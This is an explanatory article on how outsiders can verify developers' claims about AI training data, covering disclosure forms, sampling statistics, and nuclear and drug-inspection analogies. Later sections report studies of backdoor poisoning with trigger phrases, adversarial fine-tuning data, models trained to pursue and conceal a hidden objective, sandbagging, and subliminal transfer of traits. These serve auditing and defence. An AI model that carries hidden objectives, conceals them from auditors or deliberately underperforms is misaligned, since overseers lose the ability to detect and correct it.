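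The grades come from a checklist of 242 points, each marked by an evaluator as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. Important points carry more weight. Because the checklist treats optional fields as mandatory, a low grade doesn't prove that a developer has broken the law. In the published study, a second evaluator worked through each assessment with the first, and they recorded no disagreements. The study didn't test whether two people grading separately would agree.

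A summary can also earn a good grade without being true, because every flag in these summaries is "self-asserted", as Maynard puts it. Bria AI, which makes image models, received an A for usefulness and a B+ for transparency in the January assessment after stating that it trained only on licensed data. The template requires few details about such data, so a short summary could score well. If Bria had secretly added a million scraped images, the same document would have earned the same grades.

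### Mistakes made in good faith

A developer can also publish false statements without knowing it. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and their team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources to identify the licences the creators had chosen. They compared these with the licences listed on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

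Suppose someone combines five datasets, uploads the result, and attaches a permissive licence, although the creators of one of the five had forbidden commercial use. Others build on the combined version and copy its label. A developer who uses one of these later datasets can then report in good faith that all its data allows commercial use. To find the mistake, an auditor has to go back to what the original creators wrote, because checking the developer's records against the hosting site would only confirm that the developer had copied the label correctly.

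These error rates don't apply to every kind of documentation, because the audit covered mostly small fine-tuning collections, often with labels that volunteers had filled in. A developer is less likely to be wrong about a contract that its lawyers negotiated with a newspaper, or about a token count that software produced. An auditor should therefore find out who first recorded each fact and how they knew it.

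### The reasons for data decisions

Will Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, thinks that even accurate and detailed summaries would disappoint because they describe what is in a dataset but explain very little about why it is there. Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Outsiders don't know how the leading companies' crawlers discover pages or decide which to fetch first, and research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A summary that lists the resulting domains wouldn't explain why a small community's sites are missing, or how its members could challenge the decision.

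He also objects to how documentation is written. Engineers improvise and revise repeatedly as they build a dataset, but somebody later describes the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers can't see where the developer could have chosen differently.

Current disclosures also leave out much of the "what". Orr cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found in December 2025 that training data remained one of the most opaque subjects, especially its characteristics and how companies acquire it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added to the Index in 2025.

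Orr is right that reasons matter if the aim is to contest how a developer built its dataset, and they would also help an auditor. Suppose the example developer's engineers rejected a stricter threshold for the biology filter because it removed too many ordinary medical papers. The auditor would then know to test documents that fell just short of the threshold they chose. But reasons are harder to verify than contents, and a developer can easily improve its explanation afterwards when writing for publication. The auditor should ask for emails, experiment results and meeting notes from the time. For the novelist, the reasons matter less than whether the developer used her book.

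### The case for brevity

Developers can reasonably argue for disclosing less, mainly to protect trade secrets. That argument is weaker for the names of popular websites than for the recipe for a training mix, though a long ranked list of sites could still reveal something about what the developer values.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken the argument to court. It sued California in December 2025, and by Orr's account it argues that AB 2013 would take its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compel it to speak in violation of the First. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, he found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to succeed, which is different from ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where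 supporters of the law, including the Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), filed briefs in July. The appeal was still pending in late October.

OpenAI's short California statement suggests that a company can answer all twelve items without revealing anything valuable. xAI could reply that no court has decided whether such a vague answer is enough. But xAI has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, which makes its argument harder to defend.

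Developers also resist telling individual copyright holders whether their works are in the data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, urged California lawmakers not to require such disclosure. He cited the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders and suggested that lawmakers focus on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes. That cooperation helps copyright holders that have contracts with OpenAI, such as the Associated Press, more than it helps a novelist without one.

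As a compromise, the Commission recommends that copyright holders be able to ask a developer whether it scraped protected works from a domain that isn't on the published list. The developer could keep the full list private, and this would help a novelist more than a longer summary would. But developers don't have to answer, and the novelist would need to guess which pirate site had copied her book.

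### The four claims on paper

A signed document fixes the meaning of the example developer's four claims, so the developer can't later reinterpret them, but it doesn't make them true. In the EU, the Commission requires developers to complete the summary accurately and in good faith, and the AI Office can check whether they have filled it in correctly and fine them if they haven't.

The existing forms specify some of the four claims much better than others. Neither form requires the developer to state what share of its documents is machine-generated. The EU's synthetic-data field covers text that the developer generated or commissioned, so a developer could truthfully answer "no" even if 5% of the web pages it collected were machine-written. A developer that wants credit for the 1% claim has to add it and define "machine-generated" in a way that an examiner can apply.

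The claim that a dataset contains no hazardous biology instructions fits the forms even less well. The EU's field on illegal content covers measures, not results, so a developer could describe an excellent filter there without claiming that it caught everything. The field is also limited to illegal content, and hazardous biology instructions can be legal to publish.

Documentation is most useful for checking a claim that every document in a dataset passed through a named filter, because a good procedure leaves records. These records can sometimes refute the claim. If the filter's log shows 990 million documents going in and the final dataset contains a billion, at least ten million never went through the filter, and the verifier can learn this without opening any of them. Matching totals are weaker evidence that the claim is true, because an engineer could have filtered one set of documents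 and trained on another, or made up the log.

The EU summary comes close to a completeness claim, because it covers all stages of training and has a field for any other sources. A developer that leaves a source out of every field implies that it didn't use that source. If an employee later produces an email about an omitted library of pirated books, the summary will make the company's position worse. But readers can't discover the omission from the summary alone, and the company could argue that a general phrase such as "diverse domains" covered the library.

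This gives developers a reason to be vague. A precise statement that turns out to be wrong can lead to a fine, while "may include automated filtering" can hardly be wrong. Regulators can reduce the incentive by treating an evasive answer as a failure to answer. For the filtering claim, an adequate answer would give the filter's name, version and threshold, the dates it ran, and the number of documents that went in and came out. Secure hardware might eventually sign these counts as software produces them, but auditors could compare even unsigned counts with the logs.

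## What can a random sample of the data prove?

Random sampling suits the claim about machine-generated documents much better than the claim about hazardous biology, and a little arithmetic shows by how much.

### Estimating a share

The developer in the example claims that at most 1% of its billion documents are machine-generated. Suppose the verifier draws 10,000 documents at random and the reviewers judge 80 of them, or 0.8%, to be machine-generated. Assume for now that the reviewers are always right. Another draw might have turned up 70 or 95, so the verifier needs to know how far luck could have moved the result. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* documents, the 95% margin of error is about

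1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the verifier repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the samples would give a share within this margin of the true one. Here the margin is 0.17 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 0.63% and 0.97%, and the claim narrowly passes. If the verifier had found the same 0.8% in only 3,000 documents, the range would have reached 1.12%, too high to confirm the claim. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many documents.

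The size of the corpus, *N*, doesn't appear in this formula. Because no document is drawn twice, the verifier should strictly multiply the margin by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), but for a sample of 10,000 documents that factor is 0.995 with a corpus of a million and 0.999995 with a corpus of a billion. Each draw has the same 0.8% chance of producing a machine-generated document in either corpus, so the verifier learns almost exactly as much about the larger corpus as about the smaller one. At the reading speed used earlier, 10,000 documents take about 525 hours to read, or three months' work for one person.

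The same method can estimate the share of tokens, which affects the model more than the share of documents does. The verifier picks random positions in the text and reads the document at each one, so long documents come up more often.

### When the sample is clean

Suppose the verifier looks for hazardous biology instructions, reads 3,000 documents, and finds none. The margin formula is useless here because it gives a margin of zero whenever *p* is zero, whatever the sample size. Finding nothing in five documents would wrongly imply that all of a billion were clean.

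A better approach is to work out how common hazardous documents could be before a clean sample became surprising. If a share *p* of the documents is hazardous, each draw is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws in a row are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

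*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a verifier randomly samples 3,000 documents and finds none hazardous, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain a million hazardous ones.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, the specialists calculate an upper limit on its risk instead of concluding that the drug can't cause it. The limit isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

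### The chance of missing every defect

For the claim that the data contains no hazardous instructions, it helps to count documents instead of thinking in percentages. Let *D* be the number of hazardous documents among the *N*. A sample of *n* leaves out any particular document with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. It leaves out all *D* hazardous ones with probability of about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*

This is an approximation because the documents compete for places: if one hazardous document is outside the sample, there is slightly less room outside it for the others. The difference is negligible when *D* is small compared with *N*. If the verifier will accept a probability *β* of missing them all, solving for *n* gives the sample size:

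*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

For the billion documents and a *β* of 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Hazardous documents in the corpus | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 million | 50 million hours |
| 10 | 259 million | 14 million hours |
| 100 | 29.5 million | 1.55 million hours |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 157,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 16,000 hours |
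| 1 million | 3,000 | 160 hours |

The bottom row again follows the rule of three. The top row shows why sampling can't establish that a corpus contains no hazardous documents. If it contains only one, the verifier would have to read 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of drawing it.

Nuclear inspectors rely on this formula. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant that stores 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium in each. The inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg has gone missing. Someone who took that much by emptying containers would have to empty 75 of them, so *D* is 75, and the inspectors need to check 470 containers. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the approximation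 never overstates the number of items needed by more than three in cases relevant to safeguards.

Sampling works for the fuel plant because the inspectors have a reason to choose 75. They divide an amount of uranium worth worrying about by the amount each container holds. Hazardous biology has no agreed equivalent. If it took at least a thousand documents to make a model dangerous, a sample of three million would be a serious check, and software could do the first reading. If ten were enough, the verifier would need to sample a quarter of the corpus.

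An overseer could also accept a lower chance of detection. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels. A 20% chance of drawing at least one of 1,000 hazardous documents requires a sample of about 223,000 documents instead of three million. That risk of exposure might well deter a developer that faces a large fine, but finding no hazardous documents in such a sample would be very poor evidence that the data is clean.

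### When reviewers make mistakes

So far, the reviewers have recognised every hazardous document they read. If they recognise each one only with probability *s*, a particular hazardous document gets caught only if the verifier draws it *and* a reviewer recognises it, which happens with probability *s* × *n*/*N*. The chance of missing all *D* becomes about

(1 − *s* × *n*/*N*)^*D*

With an *s* of 0.8, the sample needed to catch at least one of 1,000 hazardous documents rises from 3 million to 3.7 million. That increase is tolerable, but if there is only one hazardous document, even reading the whole corpus would give only an 80% chance of catching it. The IAEA also distinguishes the probability of sampling a defect from the probability of recognizing it, and warns that if measurements can miss a defect, a sample of the planned size won't reach the planned detection probability.

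The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent of one another. If no reviewer can read Hungarian, *s* is zero for hazardous instructions in Hungarian, and a larger sample won't help.

False alarms can undermine a claim about shares just as much. If 0.8% of the documents are machine-generated, and the reviewers recognise 80% of those but wrongly flag 0.5% of the human-written ones, they will report about 1.1%, and an honest developer will fail the test. Reading more documents narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate.

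Reviewers can disagree by far more than the margin of sampling error. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus of about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. For 23 of the languages, native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 random documents and marked defects. In Czech, the 95% interval for the share of unnatural text, such as word lists written for search engines or obvious machine translation, runs from 24% to 30%. This interval covers only the error from random sampling and not the disagreement between reviewers, although one Czech reviewer marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and another only 1%.

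Plainer defects were easier for the reviewers to judge. They found that between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. Judging whether a document is machine-generated is probably more like judging whether it is unnatural than whether it is in Bosnian, so anyone verifying the 1% claim should have several people judge the same documents and publish how often they disagree.

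### Who draws the sample, and from what list?

This arithmetic depends on three conditions. The verifier, not the developer, must control how the sample is drawn. The list of documents must be complete and fixed before the draw. A reviewer must also be able to recognise a defect by looking at one document at a time.

If the verifier holds a copy of the corpus, controlling the draw is simple, because the verifier can generate the random numbers. It is harder when the data has to stay with the developer. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) propose a protocol for this case:

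1. The developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every document and sends the signed list of fingerprints to several independent servers.
2. The servers record when the list arrived. They reject it if the random number that will pick the sample is already out.
3. A public network that nobody controls alone emits a new random number every three seconds. One of these numbers, emitted just after the servers have recorded the list, determines which documents the developer must reveal.
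4. Anyone can recompute the selection and check the revealed documents against their fingerprints. A selected document that the developer fails to produce counts as a failure.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests taking randomness from a public lottery for a similar purpose, because anyone able to rig a lottery would have a more profitable use for that ability.

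A developer might register many slightly different lists and publish only the one whose random sample contains the fewest bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten items in a thousand are bad, a 10% sample misses all of them 35% of the time. A developer who secretly makes five attempts gets at least one such sample 88% of the time. To prevent this, they propose that the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance and that each server accept only one list under that name.

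For a corpus of a billion documents, the list would be 67 gigabytes, at 67 bytes per item. The current protocol leaves only a few seconds between signing the list and drawing the sample, so the parties would have to agree on a later draw.

Even a perfectly random sample covers only the documents on the list, so it can't test the claim that the developer used nothing else. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that the *declared* nuclear material in 61 states had remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether those states had any undeclared material (NEI Magazine, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

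The last condition, that a defect must be visible in a single document, fails for several kinds of problem. Someone who poisons a dataset may use documents that look ordinary. A reviewer who reads one copy of a news story can't tell that the corpus holds 10,000 more. A dangerous procedure could be split across three documents that each look harmless.

### Sampling the small parts of a corpus

A plain random sample represents each part of the corpus roughly in proportion to its size, so it includes very little from the small parts. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, illustrate this with mC4, a web corpus in 101 languages. A random sentence from mC4 has a more than 63% chance of being in one of the eight largest languages, whose data is all of nearly perfect quality. A verifier could read hundreds of sentences without seeing any in Shona, one of the smaller languages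 in the corpus.

In stratified sampling, the verifier divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The verifier then weights each result by the size of its group to get a figure for the whole corpus. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a small example from the previous version of the HPLT corpus. For each language, reviewers read 50 random documents from each of four groups of web crawls, sorted by source and age. Unnatural text was about half as common in the newer Common Crawl material as in the other three groups, which helped the team choose the next crawls to use.

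Strata can also reduce the sample needed to find hazardous documents. If 1,000 of them were all among 20 million biology documents, a random sample of about 60,000 from that group would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample from the whole corpus would have to be three million to have the same chance. But this reduction depends on sorting the documents correctly. If a classifier had put the hazardous documents under cookery, a verifier sampling the biology group would miss them, and a developer that knew which groups got little attention could hide documents there.

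The IAEA counters this kind of evasion by choosing sample sizes for every stratum that keep the overall chance of a miss at or below *β*, however the thief divides up the theft. In one example, a thief takes 600 kg of uranium from each of two strata and 300 kg from three others. The inspectors have a 30% chance of missing each of the two larger thefts, but only a 4.4% chance of missing all five thefts. If every document counts equally, the verifier following this rule samples the same fraction of every stratum. This loses the saving but protects against a developer that hides things.

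### 100 lines from each of 205 corpora

In the best-known sample audit of web text, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check five public datasets used for language models and machine translation. They took 100 random lines, or all the lines if there were fewer, from each of 205 parts of these datasets, where each part covered one language or language pair. A volunteer labelled each line as correct or as having a particular fault, such as being in the wrong language or not being language at all. The volunteers read between 0.00004% and 0.002% of the sentences in each dataset.

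The samples were enough to reveal serious problems. In 87 of the 205 corpora, fewer than half of the sampled lines were usable, and in 15 none were correct. With 100 lines, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, which hardly matters when a corpus labelled as one language consists mostly of another. If all 100 lines are bad, the rule of three implies that at most about 3% of a large corpus is correct, so it may still contain some usable text.

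The work also took little time. A native speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, though a volunteer who didn't know the language being checked might need two hours with a dictionary. On a subset of one translation dataset, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was usable. That is accurate enough to spot a corpus that is mostly junk, but not to check a 1% limit on junk.

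Kreutzer and colleagues chose to focus on the smallest languages and on those for which they had speakers, so their averages don't describe the full datasets. The averages also depend heavily on weighting. In mC4, 72% of the sampled sentences were correct when languages were weighted equally, but 93% were when languages were weighted by size. A developer could truthfully publish the 93% figure even if the data for some languages were nearly useless.

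Later audits have supported some of the results. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), a study of corpora in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, notes that Kreutzer's team found only 12% of the sampled English–Lombard translations in one dataset usable. A separate audit of Lombard text in three datasets, including that one, found that 12.8% of it was correct.

### Personal data in 12.8 billion images

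Finding rarer defects requires a bigger sample. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal information in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. They took a random 0.1% of the dataset, but those 12.8 million pairs were still too many to inspect by hand, so they used software to flag likely cases and then checked the flagged images manually.

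To find résumés, they extracted the text from each image and searched it for words such as "curriculum vitae". This produced 3,770 candidates, of which they could download 3,634. They discarded the illegible and obviously fake ones, which left 805. Then they looked for a public profile or news story that matched the name and at least three other details, and confirmed that 168 of the résumés belonged to real people. As the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, this suggests about 168,000 in all. Their 95% interval runs from 136,000 to 200,000, somewhat wider than usual because they made several estimates from the same data.

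The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Hong and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound because the keyword search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile. As with the reviewer's *s*, if the search had caught only half of the résumés that met their criteria, the true number would be about twice as high.

The fixed list also caused problems. CommonPool consists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. All the links worked in 2023, but by April 2025, 21.4% of those in the sample had failed. Links whose captions mentioned credit cards or social security numbers had failed slightly more often than average, so the remaining images weren't a perfectly random sample of the originals. A verifier of training data should therefore insist on the documents as the developer used them, not a list of their sources.

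CommonPool's creators had tried to protect privacy by running face-detection software on the images so that the download program would blur any detected faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. It detected faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none, and the researchers checked these and confirmed that 854 showed human faces. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is between 100 and 119 million images with faces that the blurring missed, although most of the faces were very small. A sample of fewer than one image in 100,000 was enough to show that many faces would be left unblurred even if every image had gone through a face detector.

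## What would reading every item catch, and what would it still miss?

Sampling works well for finding bad documents if it takes many of them to do harm. Researchers have measured how many it takes for data poisoning, in which someone places documents in the training data to teach the model a behaviour its developer did not intend.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make each model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016%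 of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That share of the example developer's corpus would be a million documents, and a random sample of 3,000 would very probably include at least one of them.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose instead that someone has hidden 250 poisoned documents among the billion. The detection formula for random samples gives these results, if a person spends a minute on each document and works 2,000 hours a year:

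| Documents examined | Chance of including a poisoned one | One person's reading time | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 167 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 million | 22% | 8 years | 10 hours |
| 11.9 million | 95% | 99 years | 5 days |
| 1 billion | 100% | 8,300 years | 14 months |

A minute is about a third of the time needed to read an average document properly, and the table assumes that reviewers never overlook a poisoned one. After finding one, the developer still has to find most of the others to make the model safe.

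The last column uses the speed of the document classifier described earlier. A machine can easily get through the corpus, but it may not recognise a poisoned document. A classifier that recognised 80% of them would leave about 50 in the corpus, and even 100 were too few for the attack to work in the experiments. But an attacker who expected such a scan could plant five times as many. If the classifier also wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, people would have a million false alarms to check.

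A more complicated behaviour might take more than 250 documents, since Souly and colleagues mostly tested simple ones. Their largest training set was about a quarter the size of the example corpus. They also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. We can learn little about hazardous biology from the figure of 250, because learning to react to a phrase is different from learning a laboratory procedure.

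### Examples that look harmless one at a time

A classifier that judges each document separately can miss harm that comes from many documents together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied this problem in fine-tuning, where a customer trains a company's finished model further on a much smaller dataset. They assembled eight malicious datasets and five ordinary ones. Each example in the malicious datasets was harmless enough to pass a content filter, but a model trained on the whole set would comply with harmful requests.

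An AI auditor built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each case 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most 1% of audits of ordinary datasets raised a false alarm.

| What the auditor could do | Audits of malicious datasets that raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| Question the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| View training examples | 23.1% |
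| Both | 20.3% |
| Both, with a summary of the entire dataset | 43.7% |
| Everything above, plus run code and tailored safety tests | 56.2% |

The summary is the closest thing here to reading every item, because other AI models read all the examples in batches and condensed what they found. The auditor tended to miss an attack that made up only 1% of one dataset when it viewed a few examples, but the summary exposed it. However, pooling ten separate audits without a summary raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 50.7%, so some of the benefit may come from looking more often.

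The exact percentages are fragile because each set of tools had only 100 audits of ordinary datasets, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single mistake. At that rate, removing only the ability to run code cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at a 5% false-alarm rate this made almost no difference. The finding that seeing the data helps more than questioning the model is more reliable. On a measure that covers all thresholds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditor scored 0.849 with the data alone and 0.563 with questions alone.

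### Four teams and a hidden objective

In a similar experiment in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of human auditors to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model first trained on invented documents about roughly fifty biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

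Three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, the teams tested the model's behaviour, studied its internals with interpretability tools, and analysed the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without access to the data failed.

This is weaker evidence for data access than it sounds. The team that failed also lacked the model's weights and could only send it prompts, so the game can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights. The interpretability tool doesn't separate them either, because Anthropic had trained it on the same invented documents. And if access had made no difference and one team had failed by chance, it would have been this team one time in four.

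Small games of this kind can't yield reliable detection rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) makes this point about its own game, in which one team of auditors searched ten models for those that deliberately underperformed on tests. The team couldn't repeat the game because it would already have known the answers.

A more serious problem is that the training documents described the biases in plain words, so a team could more or less identify them by searching the data. If a model developed a bad behavior by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

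Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AuditBench* that this matters. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them without access to the training data. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation and 58% using the best tool, with ten guesses allowed each time. That tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when the models had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. So auditors can sometimes do without the data, and Anthropic's game was probably easier than a realistic case.

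The game is reasonable evidence that training data can help auditors find a hidden objective, but it can't show how much the data helps.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Even an inspector who read every item perfectly could miss some problems. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

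1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same underlying model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the cat far more than it did before.

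An inspector could read every one of these lists and find nothing objectionable. The trait can also be more harmful than a fondness for cats. Egler and colleagues tested eight malicious datasets, one of which consisted of numbers from a misaligned teacher, and their auditor caught that one less often than any other.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, it acquires a similar shift and therefore the same preference for cats.

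Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues reported that in open models the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

Subliminal learning also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student to prefer wolves, with a standard introductory instruction before every list of numbers. The student named the wolf in about 50% of its answers with the same instruction in place, but in only 13% without it, not far above the original model's 9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. But Cloud's team got its most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

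In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues challenged the idea that LoRA itself is responsible for the effect. When they trained all the student's weights on 25,800 lists of numbers, they too found almost no effect. The student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% with the smallest LoRA add-on. But they restored the effect in large add-ons by penalising big changes to the weights or by supplying more data. Passing on the preference took orders of magnitude more data when they trained all the weights than when they trained a very small add-on.

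That makes the result from Nief and colleagues less reassuring for large training runs, which have plenty of data. But the students in these experiments trained only on numbers from a single teacher. Machine-written web pages come from many models with different instructions, so their quirks may largely cancel out. A developer that uses one model to write much of the training data for a closely related model has more reason to worry.

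The effect can extend to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers and then used them to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a cat-trained student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat about nine percentage points more often than before. They could also identify the trait of nearly every student by checking which words the changes in its weights favoured. A verifier with the weights from before and after training might therefore find a trait that no reader of the data would notice.

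Deliberate attacks can exploit related effects. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning effect that survived every data-level defence tested. Reading the items may still help against this poisoning, because Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and AI judges could often spot subtle traces in the data.

### When origin matters more than content

Two lists of numbers can look equally harmless and still affect a model differently because different teacher models generated them. For data like this, a verifier may learn more from an item's source than from its content.

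The EU's summary template already asks which models produced a developer's synthetic data, but a name alone wouldn't show that an ordinary model had been given an unusual instruction, as the cat-loving teacher was. A useful record would also include the teacher's instructions and any extra training it had. If the example developer had generated some of its billion documents itself, it could keep such a record, and an auditor could check it as part of the controls on where data comes from. Probably nobody has such a record for the machine-written pages that the developer collected from the web.

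A reputable source doesn't make a document safe either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, so a verifier still has a reason to scan a page known to come from Wikipedia.

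## How does an auditor test the process that selects and filters the data?

Makers of injectable drugs also have to look for rare defects in something they can't inspect in full. Testing a vial for sterility means opening it, so the manufacturer can't sell the vials it tests. If 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated, a test of 20 vials has only an 18% chance of including a bad one. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2004 guidance on sterile drugs gives the example of a batch of 10,000 vials with 0.1% contaminated, which would pass a 20-vial test 98% of the time.

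Regulators therefore make manufacturers validate the process as well. According to FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), inspection and testing alone can't adequately assure quality. The manufacturer gathers evidence in three stages: it designs the process, shows that the process works at commercial scale with the usual staff, and keeps checking during routine production. The FDA asks for special attention to process controls when a defect, such as microbial contamination, is hard to sample or detect. A few hazardous documents among a billion are similarly hard to sample or detect.

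### Trial runs with growth medium

A drug manufacturer tests a filling line by running it with a nutrient broth in place of the drug, which is called a media fill. Staff then incubate the sealed vials for at least 14 days, and any microbe that got in multiplies until an examiner can see the growth.

The FDA suggests starting with 5,000 to 10,000 vials per run. A new line needs at least three successful runs in a row, and the manufacturer then repeats the test every six months. The manufacturer should investigate if one vial in a run of that size is contaminated, and validate the line again if two are.

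Much of the guidance is about keeping the trial realistic. The run should include the usual interruptions and shift changes, and staff may not throw away more vials after an interruption than they would in normal production. Unusually clean air during the trial would make the process look better than it is. The laboratory also adds a few microbes to some of the broth to check that they grow, because if the broth can't support growth, a clean result doesn't show that the process kept microbes out.

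If 10,000 vials all test clean, the rule of three shows only that the contamination rate is probably below 0.03%. Yet the FDA wants sterilisation processes to leave at most a one-in-a-million chance of a surviving microbe. Manufacturers can support that figure because heat kills a roughly constant fraction of the surviving microbes each minute, so they can calculate how long to apply it. Text filters don't work this way, since running the same filter twice catches nothing new. An auditor can use a trial run as drug makers do, but can't claim the same one-in-a-million assurance.

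### Following documents through the pipeline

Suppose the developer in the example fed 1.1 billion documents to its hazardous-biology filter, in 11,000 batches of 100,000. The filter removed 100 million documents, and the developer trained on the remaining billion.

The auditor starts by tracing a few documents through the whole pipeline in both directions. Tracing back from the final dataset to the source can reveal that a document bypassed the filter, perhaps because an engineer added a collection of textbooks after the filtering step. Tracing forward from the original crawl shows which step removed a document and whether the logs record the removal.

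Then the auditor asks whether the filter could work if everyone used it as intended. This is a test of design. For a biology filter, the main questions would be:

- Does every source of data pass through it, including licensed books and machine-written text?
- Does it read the whole document? The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* splits long documents into chunks and flags the document if any chunk scores too high.
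- Can it recognise hazardous material in other languages, or in a scanned page with poor text recognition?
- If the software crashes on a document, does the pipeline discard that document or let it through?
- Who chose the threshold, and who can change it?

A filter's threshold can matter as much as its classifier. *Deep Ignorance* reports results for two thresholds on the data for the last stage of training. At 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter removed 4.96% of the documents. At 0.5, it removed 2.02%.

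### Did the filter work the whole time?

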